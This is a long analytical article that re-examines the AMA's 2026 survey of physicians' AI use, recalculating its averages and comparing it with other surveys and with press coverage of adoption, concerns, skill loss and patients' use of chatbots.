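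Recognition and undercounting could therefore account for part of the rise from 38% to 72%, but are unlikely to account for most of it. The largest increase was in research summaries, which went from 6% to 39%. A doctor usually has to ask for such a summary, so the tool is unlikely to go unnoticed in an EHR for two years. An increase that large would be hard to explain unless many more doctors were actually using AI.

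### How many tasks each doctor gives to AI

The AMA also reports that the average number of use cases rose from 1.1 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2026, which it presents as doctors incorporating a broader range of applications. The average includes respondents who use no AI, so it would also rise if more doctors started using AI.

The AMA doesn't state this, but the shares for individual tasks show it. If 39 out of 100 doctors tick one task and 30 tick another, they have made 69 ticks, an average of 0.69 each. Adding up the shares for every task therefore gives the average per respondent. In 2023 the AMA published the shares for all 15 tasks, and they add up to 1.14, which matches its average of 1.1.

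For 2026, the AMA published current use for only the top seven tasks. Their shares are 39%, 30%, 28%, 28%, 19%, 18% and 17%, which add up to 1.79 tasks per respondent. If the average covered only the 72% who named a use, these seven tasks alone would bring it to about 2.5 (1.79 ÷ 0.72), which is more than the reported 2.3 even without the other ten tasks.

The average much more plausibly covers all respondents than only the 81%. An average over all respondents leaves about 5% for each of the other ten tasks. An average over only the 81% is barely possible, because those ten tasks would then have to average about 1% each. Two of them, customer-service chatbots and health recommendations for patients, each stood at 10% in 2024, so both would have had to fall sharply while overall AI use was growing fast.

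Dividing the average by the share of explicit users gives the number of use cases per user.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average use cases per respondent | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Share naming at least one use case | 38% | 72% |
| Average use cases per explicit user | About 2.9 | About 3.2 |

By this calculation, the average number of use cases per user has hardly changed. If users in 2026 had still averaged 2.9 use cases, the overall average would have risen to 2.1. So about 1.0 of the 1.2-point increase came from the larger share of doctors who use AI, and only about 0.2 from more use cases per user.

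Even that 0.2 may come partly from the longer list. If about 5% of respondents chose each of the two new use cases, similar to the other less common ones, the two would add 0.1 to the average per respondent. Without them, the average per user would be about 3.1. Because the averages are rounded to one decimal place, the difference between 2.9 and 3.1 is too small to mean much.

Individual doctors may still be finding new tasks for AI. Those who started in 2023 may now use it for five or six things, while newcomers use it for one or two and pull the average down. The AMA could check this by publishing how many doctors ticked one use case, two, and so on. It could follow the same doctors over time only if it had surveyed them in more than one wave.

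A doctor who reports three use cases may also be using only one tool. A doctor with one AI scribe could reasonably tick both visit notes and progress notes. One who relies on a single chatbot could tick research summaries, assistive diagnosis and translation, and so could a doctor who uses a separate product for each.

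## Which tasks physicians give to AI

The AMA published 2026 figures for the seven most common of the 17 AI uses it listed. Each percentage is a share of all doctors who answered the question, including those who don't use AI.

| Use case | 2024 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | +26 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% | +10 |
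| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% | +7 |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | +16 |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | +5 |

Although 72% of doctors named at least one use of AI, fewer than 40% named the most common one, research summaries. Just over half of the doctors who use AI use it for this task. The next three tasks are too close to rank, since the margin of error on each is about 2.5 percentage points.

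The share of physicians using AI for research summaries tripled from 13% to 39% in the roughly 14 months between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. The share using it for visit notes and billing rose from 21% to 28%. Between 2023 and 2024, the two uses had grown by similar amounts, with research summaries rising from 6% to 13% and visit notes and billing from 13% to 21%.

Chart summaries, which like research summaries are for the doctor to read, had the second-largest rise. Tasks in which AI drafts text for the record or for patients gained only 7 to 10 points. Doximity found a similar pattern among its members. Their use of AI for literature search rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 35% the following winter, while their use of AI scribes rose from 20% to 29%.

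This is the opposite of what doctors' stated priorities would have suggested. In the AMA's 2024 wave, 80% considered AI for visit notes and billing relevant to their practice, and 59% were enthusiastic about it. The figures for research summaries were 65% and 43%. Ease of access probably explains much of this, because a doctor can use a reference chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. Chart summaries depend on the hospital's EHR, but EHR companies have been building them into software that hospitals already own. The chatbots also improved over this period, and the survey can't separate the effect of that from ease of access.

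### What each task involves and what the doctor must check

A doctor who wants a research summary might ask whether a blood thinner is safe for a patient with failing kidneys, and get a few paragraphs with references. OpenEvidence, a popular tool for this, is free for qualified medical professionals and looks much like Google Search, according to *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*. O'Reilly reports that the JAMA Network, the AMA's family of journals, agreed in 2025 to let OpenEvidence use the full text of its articles.

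The doctor should open the references before relying on the answer. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* warns that chatbots can cite articles that don't exist or get the authors wrong. Even a real article may not support the claim. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often test AI by whether its answers agree with human judgments, which doesn't show that the sources support those answers.

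The second use case covers discharge instructions, which tell a patient what to do at home; care plans, which set out the treatment to come; and progress notes, which record how the patient is doing. AI drafts of discharge summaries, a related document, can be nearly as good as doctors' own. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs without knowing which version came from AI. They found the AI versions as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. The two clinicians who reviewed each pair both trusted 85% of the AI versions and 96% of the doctors'.

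Physicians need to read every draft because serious errors, though rare, do occur. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 emergency department drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the error, and the least experienced one left it in. Instructions written for patients need at least as much care, since a patient may act on them without asking anyone. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, evaluators judged 5% of the AI-generated instructions unsafe.

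To check a visit note, the doctor has to compare the draft with a conversation that may have ended hours ago. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a note that included a neurology referral the doctor never mentioned. A scribe also can't see the physical examination, so doctors have to say their findings aloud or add them later. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of only 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched, though the researchers had this measure for just 960 of 7,545 notes. A note may be untouched because the draft was good or because the doctor didn't read it. If the software also proposes billing codes, the doctor must check that they match the care the patient received.

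Chart summaries are harder to check because the most common fault is missing information. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a tool from the EHR company Epic (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026). The physicians reported missing information 46 times and false or invented information five times. In one serious error, a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had written "severe".

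The tool ran on a 2023 model that could handle only about 6,000 words at once. Newer models can take in far more, which should prevent some of the omissions, but not all, because the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed. Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than false statements because she has to know what should be there, which often means reading the chart that the summary was supposed to save her from reading.

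In one simulation, physicians often missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each faulty draft. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

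Doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted messages to patients than they would spend writing their own, according to a study of 146,000 portal conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits.

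Some of the trouble may come from particular products. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from two newer models that the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 and 4.39.

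Doctors who need AI to translate usually can't read the result. They can ask an interpreter to check the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as doses and warning symptoms. The AMA's label, "translation services", doesn't distinguish a translated leaflet from live interpretation during a visit.

"Assistive diagnosis" is an equally broad label. It could cover both a radiologist whose software marks a possible tumor and a family doctor who asks a chatbot what might explain a rash and a fever. The radiologist can look at the marked spot again, but the family doctor has to judge whether each suggestion fits the patient and whether the chatbot has left out a dangerous possibility.

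It is uncertain how much doctors check AI outputs. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, the 56 health care professionals who regularly used generative AI estimated that they checked about 70% of its outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Nearly two-thirds had come across at least one clinically relevant error, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The group was small, and because its members were describing their own habits, they may have overstated how much they check.

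### Why the survey can't count AI scribes

The 28% for billing codes, charts and visit notes includes doctors who use billing tools and may miss those whose AI scribes write progress notes, so it isn't the share of doctors with an AI scribe.

Adding the 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes to the figure for the other box that a scribe user would probably choose doesn't give the share of physicians who use scribes, because it counts twice anyone who ticked both. With chart summaries included, the three documentation figures add up to 86%, though only 72% of physicians named any use. The share who ticked at least one of the two boxes is between 30%, if the groups overlap completely, and 58%, if they don't overlap. Scribe users could be most of that group or a small part of it.

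Doximity asked about scribes directly, as "voice-based documentation tools such as ambient listening or AI scribes". Its figure of 29% is close to the AMA's 28%, but partly by coincidence, because the AMA's category includes other tools. Doximity also surveyed only its own members, in 15 specialties, and warns that its results may not apply to physicians in general. Experts quoted by KFF Health News estimate that a third of providers have access to a scribe, but some of those providers may not use it.

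### What doctors expected to use by the end of 2026

The AMA also asked when doctors expected to start using each tool. It found that 70% were already using AI for research summaries or expected to within the year. The figures were 65% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes; 64% for chart summaries; 61% for billing codes, charts and visit notes; 57% for translation; 50% for draft replies; and 45% for assistive diagnosis.

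These forecasts leave out doctors who rated the task below 3 out of 5 for relevance to their practice, so they don't apply to all physicians. A pathologist who never writes discharge instructions, for example, would not be in the 65%. Today's Hospitalist's *Physician use of artificial intelligence doubled since 2023* compares the 70% with the 39% who use AI for research summaries now, as if both described the same doctors.

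If 65% of doctors consider research summaries relevant, as in 2024, and none of the others will use AI for them, the forecast for all doctors is about 46% (0.70 × 0.65), a modest rise from 39%. The true figure could be higher, because the AMA doesn't say what score counted as relevant in 2024.

Doctors' earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In November 2024 the AMA asked doctors a similar question about the year ahead, which ended about two months before the 2026 survey. The AMA doesn't say whether it limited the 2024 question to doctors who found the task relevant, so the table gives both the published forecast and what the forecast would be for all doctors if the question was limited in that way.

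| Use case | Using or expecting to within a year, November 2024 | Same forecast, adjusted for relevance | Using in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 55% | 36% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 56% | 40% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 55% | 44% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 52% | 36% | 28% |
| Draft replies | 55% | 31% | 19% |
| Translation | 57% | 39% | 18% |
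| Assistive diagnosis | 51% | 28% | 17% |

Doctors' use of AI fell short of the published forecast for every task. After the adjustment, only research summaries met their forecast, and translation reached less than half of its own. This is a rough test because different doctors answered the two surveys, but it suggests that the 2026 forecasts are better evidence of what doctors want than of what they will have.

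The 2024 results also led some readers to overestimate current use. Medical Economics' *New AMA report highlights physician optimism about AI in health care* (2025) reported that 34% of physicians were already using AI for translation. That figure came from the question about timing, where the AMA had combined "already using" with plans to start immediately. On the question about current use, 14% selected translation.

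### Use outside work

Doctors use AI more in their private lives than at work. Of the 1,685 who answered, 35% use it privately every day, 29% several times a week, 13% about once a week and 12% about once a month. Another 12% never do.

The AMA describes professional adoption as mirroring "expanded personal use", but its report gives no earlier figure for personal use to show that it expanded. The AMA also counted personal use much more loosely than professional use. It told doctors to include AI-assisted internet searches and customer service chatbots in their personal use, so a doctor who reads the AI answer above her search results every day is a daily user. To report professional use, she had to recognize a specific task and consider it part of her practice.

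A doctor can plan a holiday with a chatbot without needing permission or putting patient data at risk. At work, 71% of doctors are somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when they use AI tools that their institution doesn't provide, compared with 42% for tools that it does. Some doctors who use AI daily at home may therefore use little or none with patients, but the AMA hasn't published how many.

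## The benefits and harms physicians expect

About three-quarters of the doctors in the 2026 survey said AI helps them care for patients, but just over a third were more excited than concerned about using more of it. The AMA has asked both questions in every wave of the survey.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
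| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | About 23% |

The AMA didn't publish the last figure for 2026, so the table gives 100% minus the other two answers. The AMA has also published two versions of the older figures in the first row. Its February 2025 report gave 63% for 2023 and 68% for 2024, and the AMA hasn't explained why the versions differ. The rise since 2023 is therefore either 11 or 13 points, depending on the version used.

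### Why one figure rises faster than the other

The first row counts doctors who think AI gives them at least "some advantage". In 2024, 23% of doctors saw neither an advantage nor a disadvantage, and 9% saw a disadvantage. Most of the doctors not counted were therefore only one answer on the scale away from being counted, and a single useful tool could be enough to change their answer.

The second question is about the balance between excitement and concern, and both can grow at once. Suppose a doctor starts using an AI scribe that saves her half an hour a day, but in the second week she finds a note listing a symptom the patient never mentioned. She would move into the first row of the table because she now sees an advantage for patient care, and stay in the third because her excitement and concern have both grown.

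The questions also cover different periods, since the AMA asked what advantage AI tools give doctors now but how they feel about a "potential increased use" of AI in their professional lives. A doctor can like her current tools and be wary of the ones her hospital might buy next. Since 76% of doctors see an advantage and 37% are more excited than concerned, at least 39% see an advantage without feeling that way.

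Chance could explain the latest change in excitement, a rise from 35% to 37%. If both samples were random, the margin of error for that change would be between three and four points, so TechTarget was right to call it marginal. The rise from 69% to 76% is larger than its margin of error. Both comparisons also depend on the AMA's decision to include doctors who didn't finish the 2026 survey, nearly all of whom answered these two questions.

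The first row measures what doctors believe about their own care, so it would rise whether AI was improving patients' health or only making the work feel easier.

### Ten areas of practice

The AMA asked 1,603 doctors how they expected AI to affect aspects of health care, on a five-point scale from "very harmful" to "very helpful". The 2026 chart ranks ten areas but gives the "helpful" percentage for only five. The bars run from most to least helpful, so the other five should fall between 64% and 38%. The AMA published figures for all ten in the earlier surveys.

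| Area | Helpful, 2023 | Helpful, 2024 | Helpful, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work efficiency | 69% | 75% | 78% |
| Diagnostic ability | 72% | 72% | 74% |
| Cognitive overload | 40% | 48% | 64% |
| Clinical outcomes | 61% | 62% | Not printed |
| Patient convenience | 56% | 57% | Not printed |
| Stress and burnout | 44% | 54% | Not printed |
| Value-based care (payment tied to results) | 49% | 50% | Not printed |
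| Revenue | 49% | 54% | Not printed |
| Patient-physician relationship | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| Patient privacy | 15% | 15% | 13% |

Few doctors expect harm in the top two areas. The 7% and 11% in the chart appear to be the shares who expect harm to efficiency and diagnosis.

The share of doctors expecting AI to help with cognitive overload rose 16 percentage points in about 14 months, the largest rise. Cognitive overload is the strain of keeping track of more information than one person can handle. This rise fits the growth in research and chart summaries, the two tasks that gained the most users over the same period. Some of these doctors may be describing relief they have already felt, but the AMA asked only what they expect.

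Doctors' expectations that AI would help with diagnosis barely changed, perhaps because they were already high in 2023. In 2026, 74% of doctors expected AI to help with diagnostic ability, while 17% of those who answered the question about use had AI for assistive diagnosis in their practice, so these expectations can't rest mainly on experience.

Among doctors, 38% expect AI to help the patient-physician relationship, 34% expect it to do harm and 28% expect neither. The four-point gap between the first two groups is about the size of the margin of error. A doctor with an AI scribe can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, but some patients will say less when a phone on the desk is recording them.

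The AMA correctly notes that the patient-physician relationship "still skews net positive", but doesn't mention that the share of physicians expecting AI to help it fell from 44% in 2024. That fall is too large to be due to chance alone if the samples were random. Physicians are still more hopeful than in the first wave, when 39% expected AI to harm the relationship and 34% expected it to help, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AMA Survey Reveals Physicians’ Sentiments on Healthcare AI*. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* wrongly groups the relationship with privacy as an area where physicians expect a negative effect.

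Privacy is the only one of the ten areas where more doctors expect harm (41%) than help (13%), while 46% expect neither. HealthITAnalytics reported the same 41% for 2023, so the level of concern seems not to have changed over two and a half years of growing AI use.

The AMA describes privacy as the "only net-negative area," but that covers only the ten areas in the chart. In its previous survey, in 2024, the AMA published ratings for twenty areas, including patient safety, which 56% of physicians expected AI to help, and health equity, which 33% expected it to help. According to its methodology, the 2026 survey also covered equity, but the chart omits it. Equity had the second-lowest rating in 2024, so it is the omitted area most likely to have been net-negative too.

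### Relief from burnout

Most doctors think AI could take over work that wears them out. The AMA asked 1,262 of them how, if at all, AI "could affect physician wellbeing and burnout", and let them pick several answers. Of those doctors, 73% chose reducing administrative work through automation, and 70% chose offloading or replacing some clinical tasks.

The AMA says these doctors expect AI to automate the tasks, which goes further than the question did. A doctor who thinks AI could cut her paperwork may doubt that it will, or that her hospital will ever buy the right tool. The report also shows only these two answers, both favorable, and omits the rest of the list. The ratings of the ten areas are better evidence that doctors are hopeful, since only 13% expected AI to worsen stress and burnout.

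Automating a task doesn't necessarily relieve the doctor who used to do it. If an AI scribe saves her an hour a day, she will probably feel better if she goes home an hour earlier, but she may not if her clinic fills the hour with three more patients. Trials of AI scribes have measured burnout directly, and their results are a better guide than the 70% or the 73%.

### What the 88% worried about skill loss are worried about

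The AMA states in its press release that 88% of physicians "are concerned about potential skill loss". That figure includes doctors who are only mildly concerned, and most of the strong concern is about other people's skills. The AMA asked 1,163 doctors how concerned they were that AI would cause three groups to lose skills, on a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The middle column below was calculated by subtraction because the AMA's chart doesn't give those figures.

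| Loss of skills in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current medical students and residents | 8% | 7% | 15% | 24% | 46% | 70% |
| Your colleagues | 17% | 14% | 29% | 21% | 19% | 40% |
| Yourself | 21% | 28% | 23% | 16% | 12% | 28% |

The AMA doesn't explain how it got one figure of 88% from three sets of answers. It is probably the share who chose 3 or higher for at least one group, since 85% did so for trainees and a few more would have done so only for colleagues or themselves. It can't be the share who chose anything above 1, because 92% did so for trainees alone. Only 51% chose 3 or higher for their own skills, so the 88% doesn't mean that nearly all doctors fear losing their own abilities.

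In the AMA's survey, 70% of physicians worried about medical students and residents. TechTarget misreported this as 70% of current students and residents being concerned. The AMA has not published trainees' own views.

The gap between 70% and 28% makes some sense, because experienced doctors and trainees face different risks. An experienced doctor might lose some skill at working out a diagnosis, while a trainee might never learn how. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard is confident in her mastery of what doctors do and uses AI in her practice all the time, but she worries about its effect on her students and residents.

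More doctors worry about their colleagues (40%) than about themselves (28%), a gap that is harder to explain. Most of those colleagues are trained doctors too, and many would presumably say the same about the respondents. Some respondents may overrate their own resistance to a habit they can see in others. But "colleagues" covers many people, and a doctor could be worried about only the two or three who rely on AI the most.

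Health leaders disagree about how much skill loss would matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying that everybody is uncomfortable "when the AI is not there" and that the profession has to decide which skills to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, said he used to worry that young surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which is done through small cuts, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

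Chehade's example shows that losing a skill may do little harm if nobody needs it any more. The example is less reassuring about skills that doctors need to check the AI. A doctor who can't read a scan unaided would have difficulty noticing that the software has misread it, even if the software is usually accurate.

Doctors early in their careers are more likely to be concerned about their own skills. In the AMA's survey, 35% of those with less than ten years in practice rated this concern 4 or 5, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Early-career doctors have had less time to make their skills automatic, and they will work alongside AI for much longer. Even so, they are only half as likely to worry about themselves as doctors overall are to worry about trainees.

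By specialty, the figures are 34% in primary care, 25% in medical specialties and 24% in surgical specialties. These groups are probably small, and if so, the differences between primary care and the other two are only just larger than chance would explain. A family doctor's skills may also be closer to what a chatbot offers, since much of the job is working out what undiagnosed symptoms mean.

Another 2026 survey found similar concern. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about "deskilling" from over-reliance on AI. The market research firm Ipsos conducted the survey in mid-March with 355 clinicians and 254 patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer has an interest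 in the subject because it publishes UpToDate, a reference work that competes with AI chatbots to answer doctors' questions.

The 77% is close to the AMA's 70% for trainees and well above its 28% for doctors' own skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes it as the share of physicians worried about losing their own skills, but patients also answered, so the question was evidently about clinicians in general. Wolters Kluwer's *AI survey insights* (2026), which reports an earlier survey, also singled out newer providers as concerned about deskilling, which matches the AMA's pattern by career stage.

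These figures measure physicians' worries. Experiments can test whether doctors lose skills when they use AI, and Lenharo reports early signs that some do.

### Privacy depends on who supplies the tool

In the survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy with outside AI tools, and 42% were concerned about it with their own institution's tools. The gap suggests that much of the worry is about where patients' data goes and who has agreed to protect it. But 42% is still a lot for tools that the doctors' own hospital or clinic has approved. An approved tool may still send recordings and charts to an outside company, and the hospital's contract with that company doesn't prevent a breach.

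The survey doesn't show whether concerned doctors avoid outside tools, because its question about use didn't separate outside tools from institutional ones. A doctor might also deal with her concern by leaving names and dates out of what she asks an outside tool.

Many members of the public give AI tools their medical information despite being concerned about its privacy. The health policy research organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2, and 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Of those who had used AI for health in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, and 65% of the people who had done so were concerned about its privacy.

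### What doctors want patients to ask

In 2026, the AMA asked doctors for the first time what they think of patients using AI. It reports that 70% of the 1,180 who answered consider patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health "positive" or without impact. This figure again combines two answers, and the AMA doesn't say how many doctors considered the use positive.

Doctors rated how much they want patients to use AI for each of nine tasks. The rows below leave out doctors who had no strong feelings.

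| Patients' use of AI for | Never want | Rarely want | Sometimes want | Definitely want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications and side effects | 9% | 8% | 39% | 29% |
| General health questions | 8% | 7% | 39% | 25% |
| Personalized questions about their own health | 14% | 10% | 36% | 19% |
| Reviewing their last visit note | 10% | 12% | 28% | 22% |
| Interpreting laboratory results | 21% | 16% | 30% | 13% |
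| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 21% | 14% | 30% | 10% |
| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 22% | 18% | 26% | 11% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 25% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 26% | 23% | 21% | 10% |

Physicians are less comfortable with patients using AI for tasks closer to a doctor's judgment. The share who would sometimes or definitely want patients to use it ranges from 68% for questions about medications to 31% for scans or pathology results, which describe tissue under a microscope and often establish whether a patient has cancer.

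The AMA's executive summary exaggerates the opposition to these last two uses. It states that nearly half of doctors "would never want" patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results, but the table shows that 25% chose "never" for radiology and 26% for pathology. The summary reaches nearly half by adding those who would "rarely" want it, which gives 46% and 49%. The two "never" groups could together make up half of all doctors only if hardly anyone belonged to both, which is implausible for such similar tasks.

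Later in the same report, the AMA correctly describes the result as "never or rarely". But its press release says that nearly half "strongly oppose" these uses, and O'Reilly repeats this for the AMA's news service. That description is wrong because a doctor who would rarely want something may accept it for a patient who can't get an appointment for three weeks. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* opens with "strongly oppose" and gives the correct wording two paragraphs later. Becker's Physician Leadership reports that 46% would "never" want patients using AI for radiology, nearly double the true figure.

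In the survey, 43% of doctors want patients to use AI to interpret laboratory results and 37% don't. For new symptoms, 40% do and 35% don't. Doctors are less opposed to these other kinds of interpretation than the coverage suggests.

### Doctors' guesses and patients' answers

The AMA also asked doctors how common AI use is among their patients. Thirty percent think most of their patients are probably using it, but only 8% say most of their patients disclose it, and 29% have never had a patient mention it. The AMA concludes that there is "substantial unreported activity".

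KFF's poll, conducted about a month after the AMA's survey, can be used to check these guesses. It found that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% asking about physical health and 16% about mental health. The 32% cannot be compared directly with the AMA's 30%, which is the share of doctors who believe that more than half of their patients use AI.

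Those doctors' guesses seem too high compared with KFF's figure, and having younger patients doesn't explain the gap. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June and found that 34% use chatbots for health. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 or over, and it didn't reach half in any age group. Older people also see doctors more often, so use should be lower among the patients in a typical waiting room than among the public.

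The guess that most patients use AI may still be right if it counts the AI-written answers that many search engines now put above their results. KFF found that 68% of adults had looked for health information with a search engine in the past year.

KFF's poll also makes the low disclosure figure of 8% less surprising. If about a third of a doctor's patients have used AI for health, those who disclose it can't be a majority of her patients, even if all of them tell her, so the figure isn't evidence that patients are secretive.

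Surveys of patients are better evidence of whether patients tell their doctors about using AI, and they suggest that many don't. Phreesia, a company that sells patient check-in software, reports that 48% of people who use AI for health don't tell their doctor what the chatbot said. In a February survey by the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, 23% had hidden their use of AI from a doctor and another 24% said they would, mainly for fear of being judged (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Report*). That fear may be misplaced, since Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors* reports that nearly four in five providers want patients to tell them.

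Phreesia's and KFF's results together give a rough idea of what a doctor should expect. Of 100 typical patients, about 32 would have used AI for health within a year, and about 17 of those 32 would have told a doctor. A doctor who sees 80 patients a week could therefore hear about AI quite often, even though most patients never bring it up. This would also explain why Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* found that 60% of doctors and nurses have patients who frequently bring in AI-generated information, which doesn't require that most of their patients do so.

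Patients already use AI for several of the tasks that divide doctors. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms and 20% use them to understand lab results. Neither they nor KFF asked separately about scans or pathology, the uses doctors like least. In KFF's poll, 28% of those who had used AI for health said a major reason was that their test results arrived before they could discuss them with a provider.

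Most people who ask AI about their health seem to use it alongside their doctor. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a late-2025 survey of more than 5,500 adults, in which 59% of recent users had done research with AI before seeing a doctor. But 14% said what the AI told them had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. The survey doesn't show how many of those visits were necessary.

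## What other surveys of physicians find

Other recent surveys put the share of doctors who use AI anywhere from 25% to 92%. The 25% is the share of British family doctors who used generative AI in clinical practice in January 2025. The 92% comes from a software company that asked its customers in autumn 2026 how often they use AI and left out those who don't use it at all. Differences like these explain most of the range. In two cases where organizations asked similar questions at about the same time, their results were within five percentage points of each other.

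### Surveys by companies that sell to doctors

Doximity's survey is the closest in time to the AMA's. For its *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026), the company surveyed 3,151 members in 15 specialties, some in March and April 2025 and the rest between November 2025 and January 2026. It asked "Are You Currently Using AI in Your Practice?", and the share who said they were rose from 47% in the first period to 63% in the second. Doximity has an interest in the subject because it offers doctors an AI tool for clinical reference and search, but members could take part without having used it.

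The 63% figure comes only from physicians who answered in the second survey period, in winter. Roughly 1,200 to 1,600 of the 3,151 physicians must have answered then, because Doximity reports that 54% used AI across both periods. TechTarget mistakenly reports that Doximity surveyed all 3,151 that winter.

Doximity also asked the doctors who use AI how often they use it. In spring 2025, 64% used it at least daily, and 74% did the following winter. Multiplying these figures by the share of respondents who use AI gives daily use among all respondents, which was about 30% in spring (0.47 × 0.64) and 47% in winter (0.63 × 0.74). *Doximity Releases 2026 Report on Physician AI Adoption Across 15 Medical Specialties* (Pennic, 2026) describes the rise from 47% to 63% as a rise in daily use, which overstates daily use by about 16 points in both periods.

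In a survey Doximity published in November 2026, more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that many use it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. The share using AI daily could be only a few points higher than the previous winter's 47%. The increase looks larger against the 37% in Doximity's March report because that figure averages the two earlier periods.

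In its March 2026 survey, Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, asked 355 clinicians how often they use generative AI at work. Among doctors, 52% said they use it at least once a day, 22% weekly, 10% monthly and 4% a few times a year, while 9% said they never do. Probably only about 180 of the clinicians were doctors, because the combined results fall about midway between those for doctors and nurses. The margin of error on the 52% would therefore be about seven points even if the sample were random.

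In Wolters Kluwer's surveys, the share of doctors who never use AI at work fell from 43% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, but a change in the mix of doctors who answered could explain part of it. Over roughly the same period, the share of non-users in Doximity's surveys fell from 53% to 37%.

Elation Health sells EHR and billing software with several built-in AI features to primary care doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Primary care doctors say AI saves time*. The company surveyed its own users between late September and early October 2026. *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 75% of clinicians use AI daily and 92% at least weekly, but these percentages cover only the 120 of 163 respondents who use AI.

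About 90 of those 120 clinicians use AI daily. If none of the other 43 do, the share among all 163 is 55%. The share is higher if some of the 43 use AI daily but stopped answering partway through the survey.

The growth Elation reports is also hard to judge. Pennic compares the 75% with 45% in May 2025 but notes that the newer survey covers more categories of AI. Elation Health's *Nearly 40% of Primary Care Clinicians Now Use AI Daily* gives 39.3% for a survey of 291 customers, apparently the May 2025 survey. The 45% and 39.3% may be percentages of different groups, since Elation's customers include office staff as well as clinicians.

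A fourth company, epocrates, which makes a drug-reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians and found that roughly seven in ten use AI at work.

### Government and academic surveys

The federal government runs a survey that would be well suited to measuring physicians' use of AI, but its published results don't cover AI. For the 2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey, the National Center for Health Statistics collected answers from 1,725 physicians and weighted them to represent 415,475 office-based or outpatient physicians. *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey public use file national weighted estimates* has results on electronic health records, telemedicine and the exchange of records, with a standard error for nearly every percentage.

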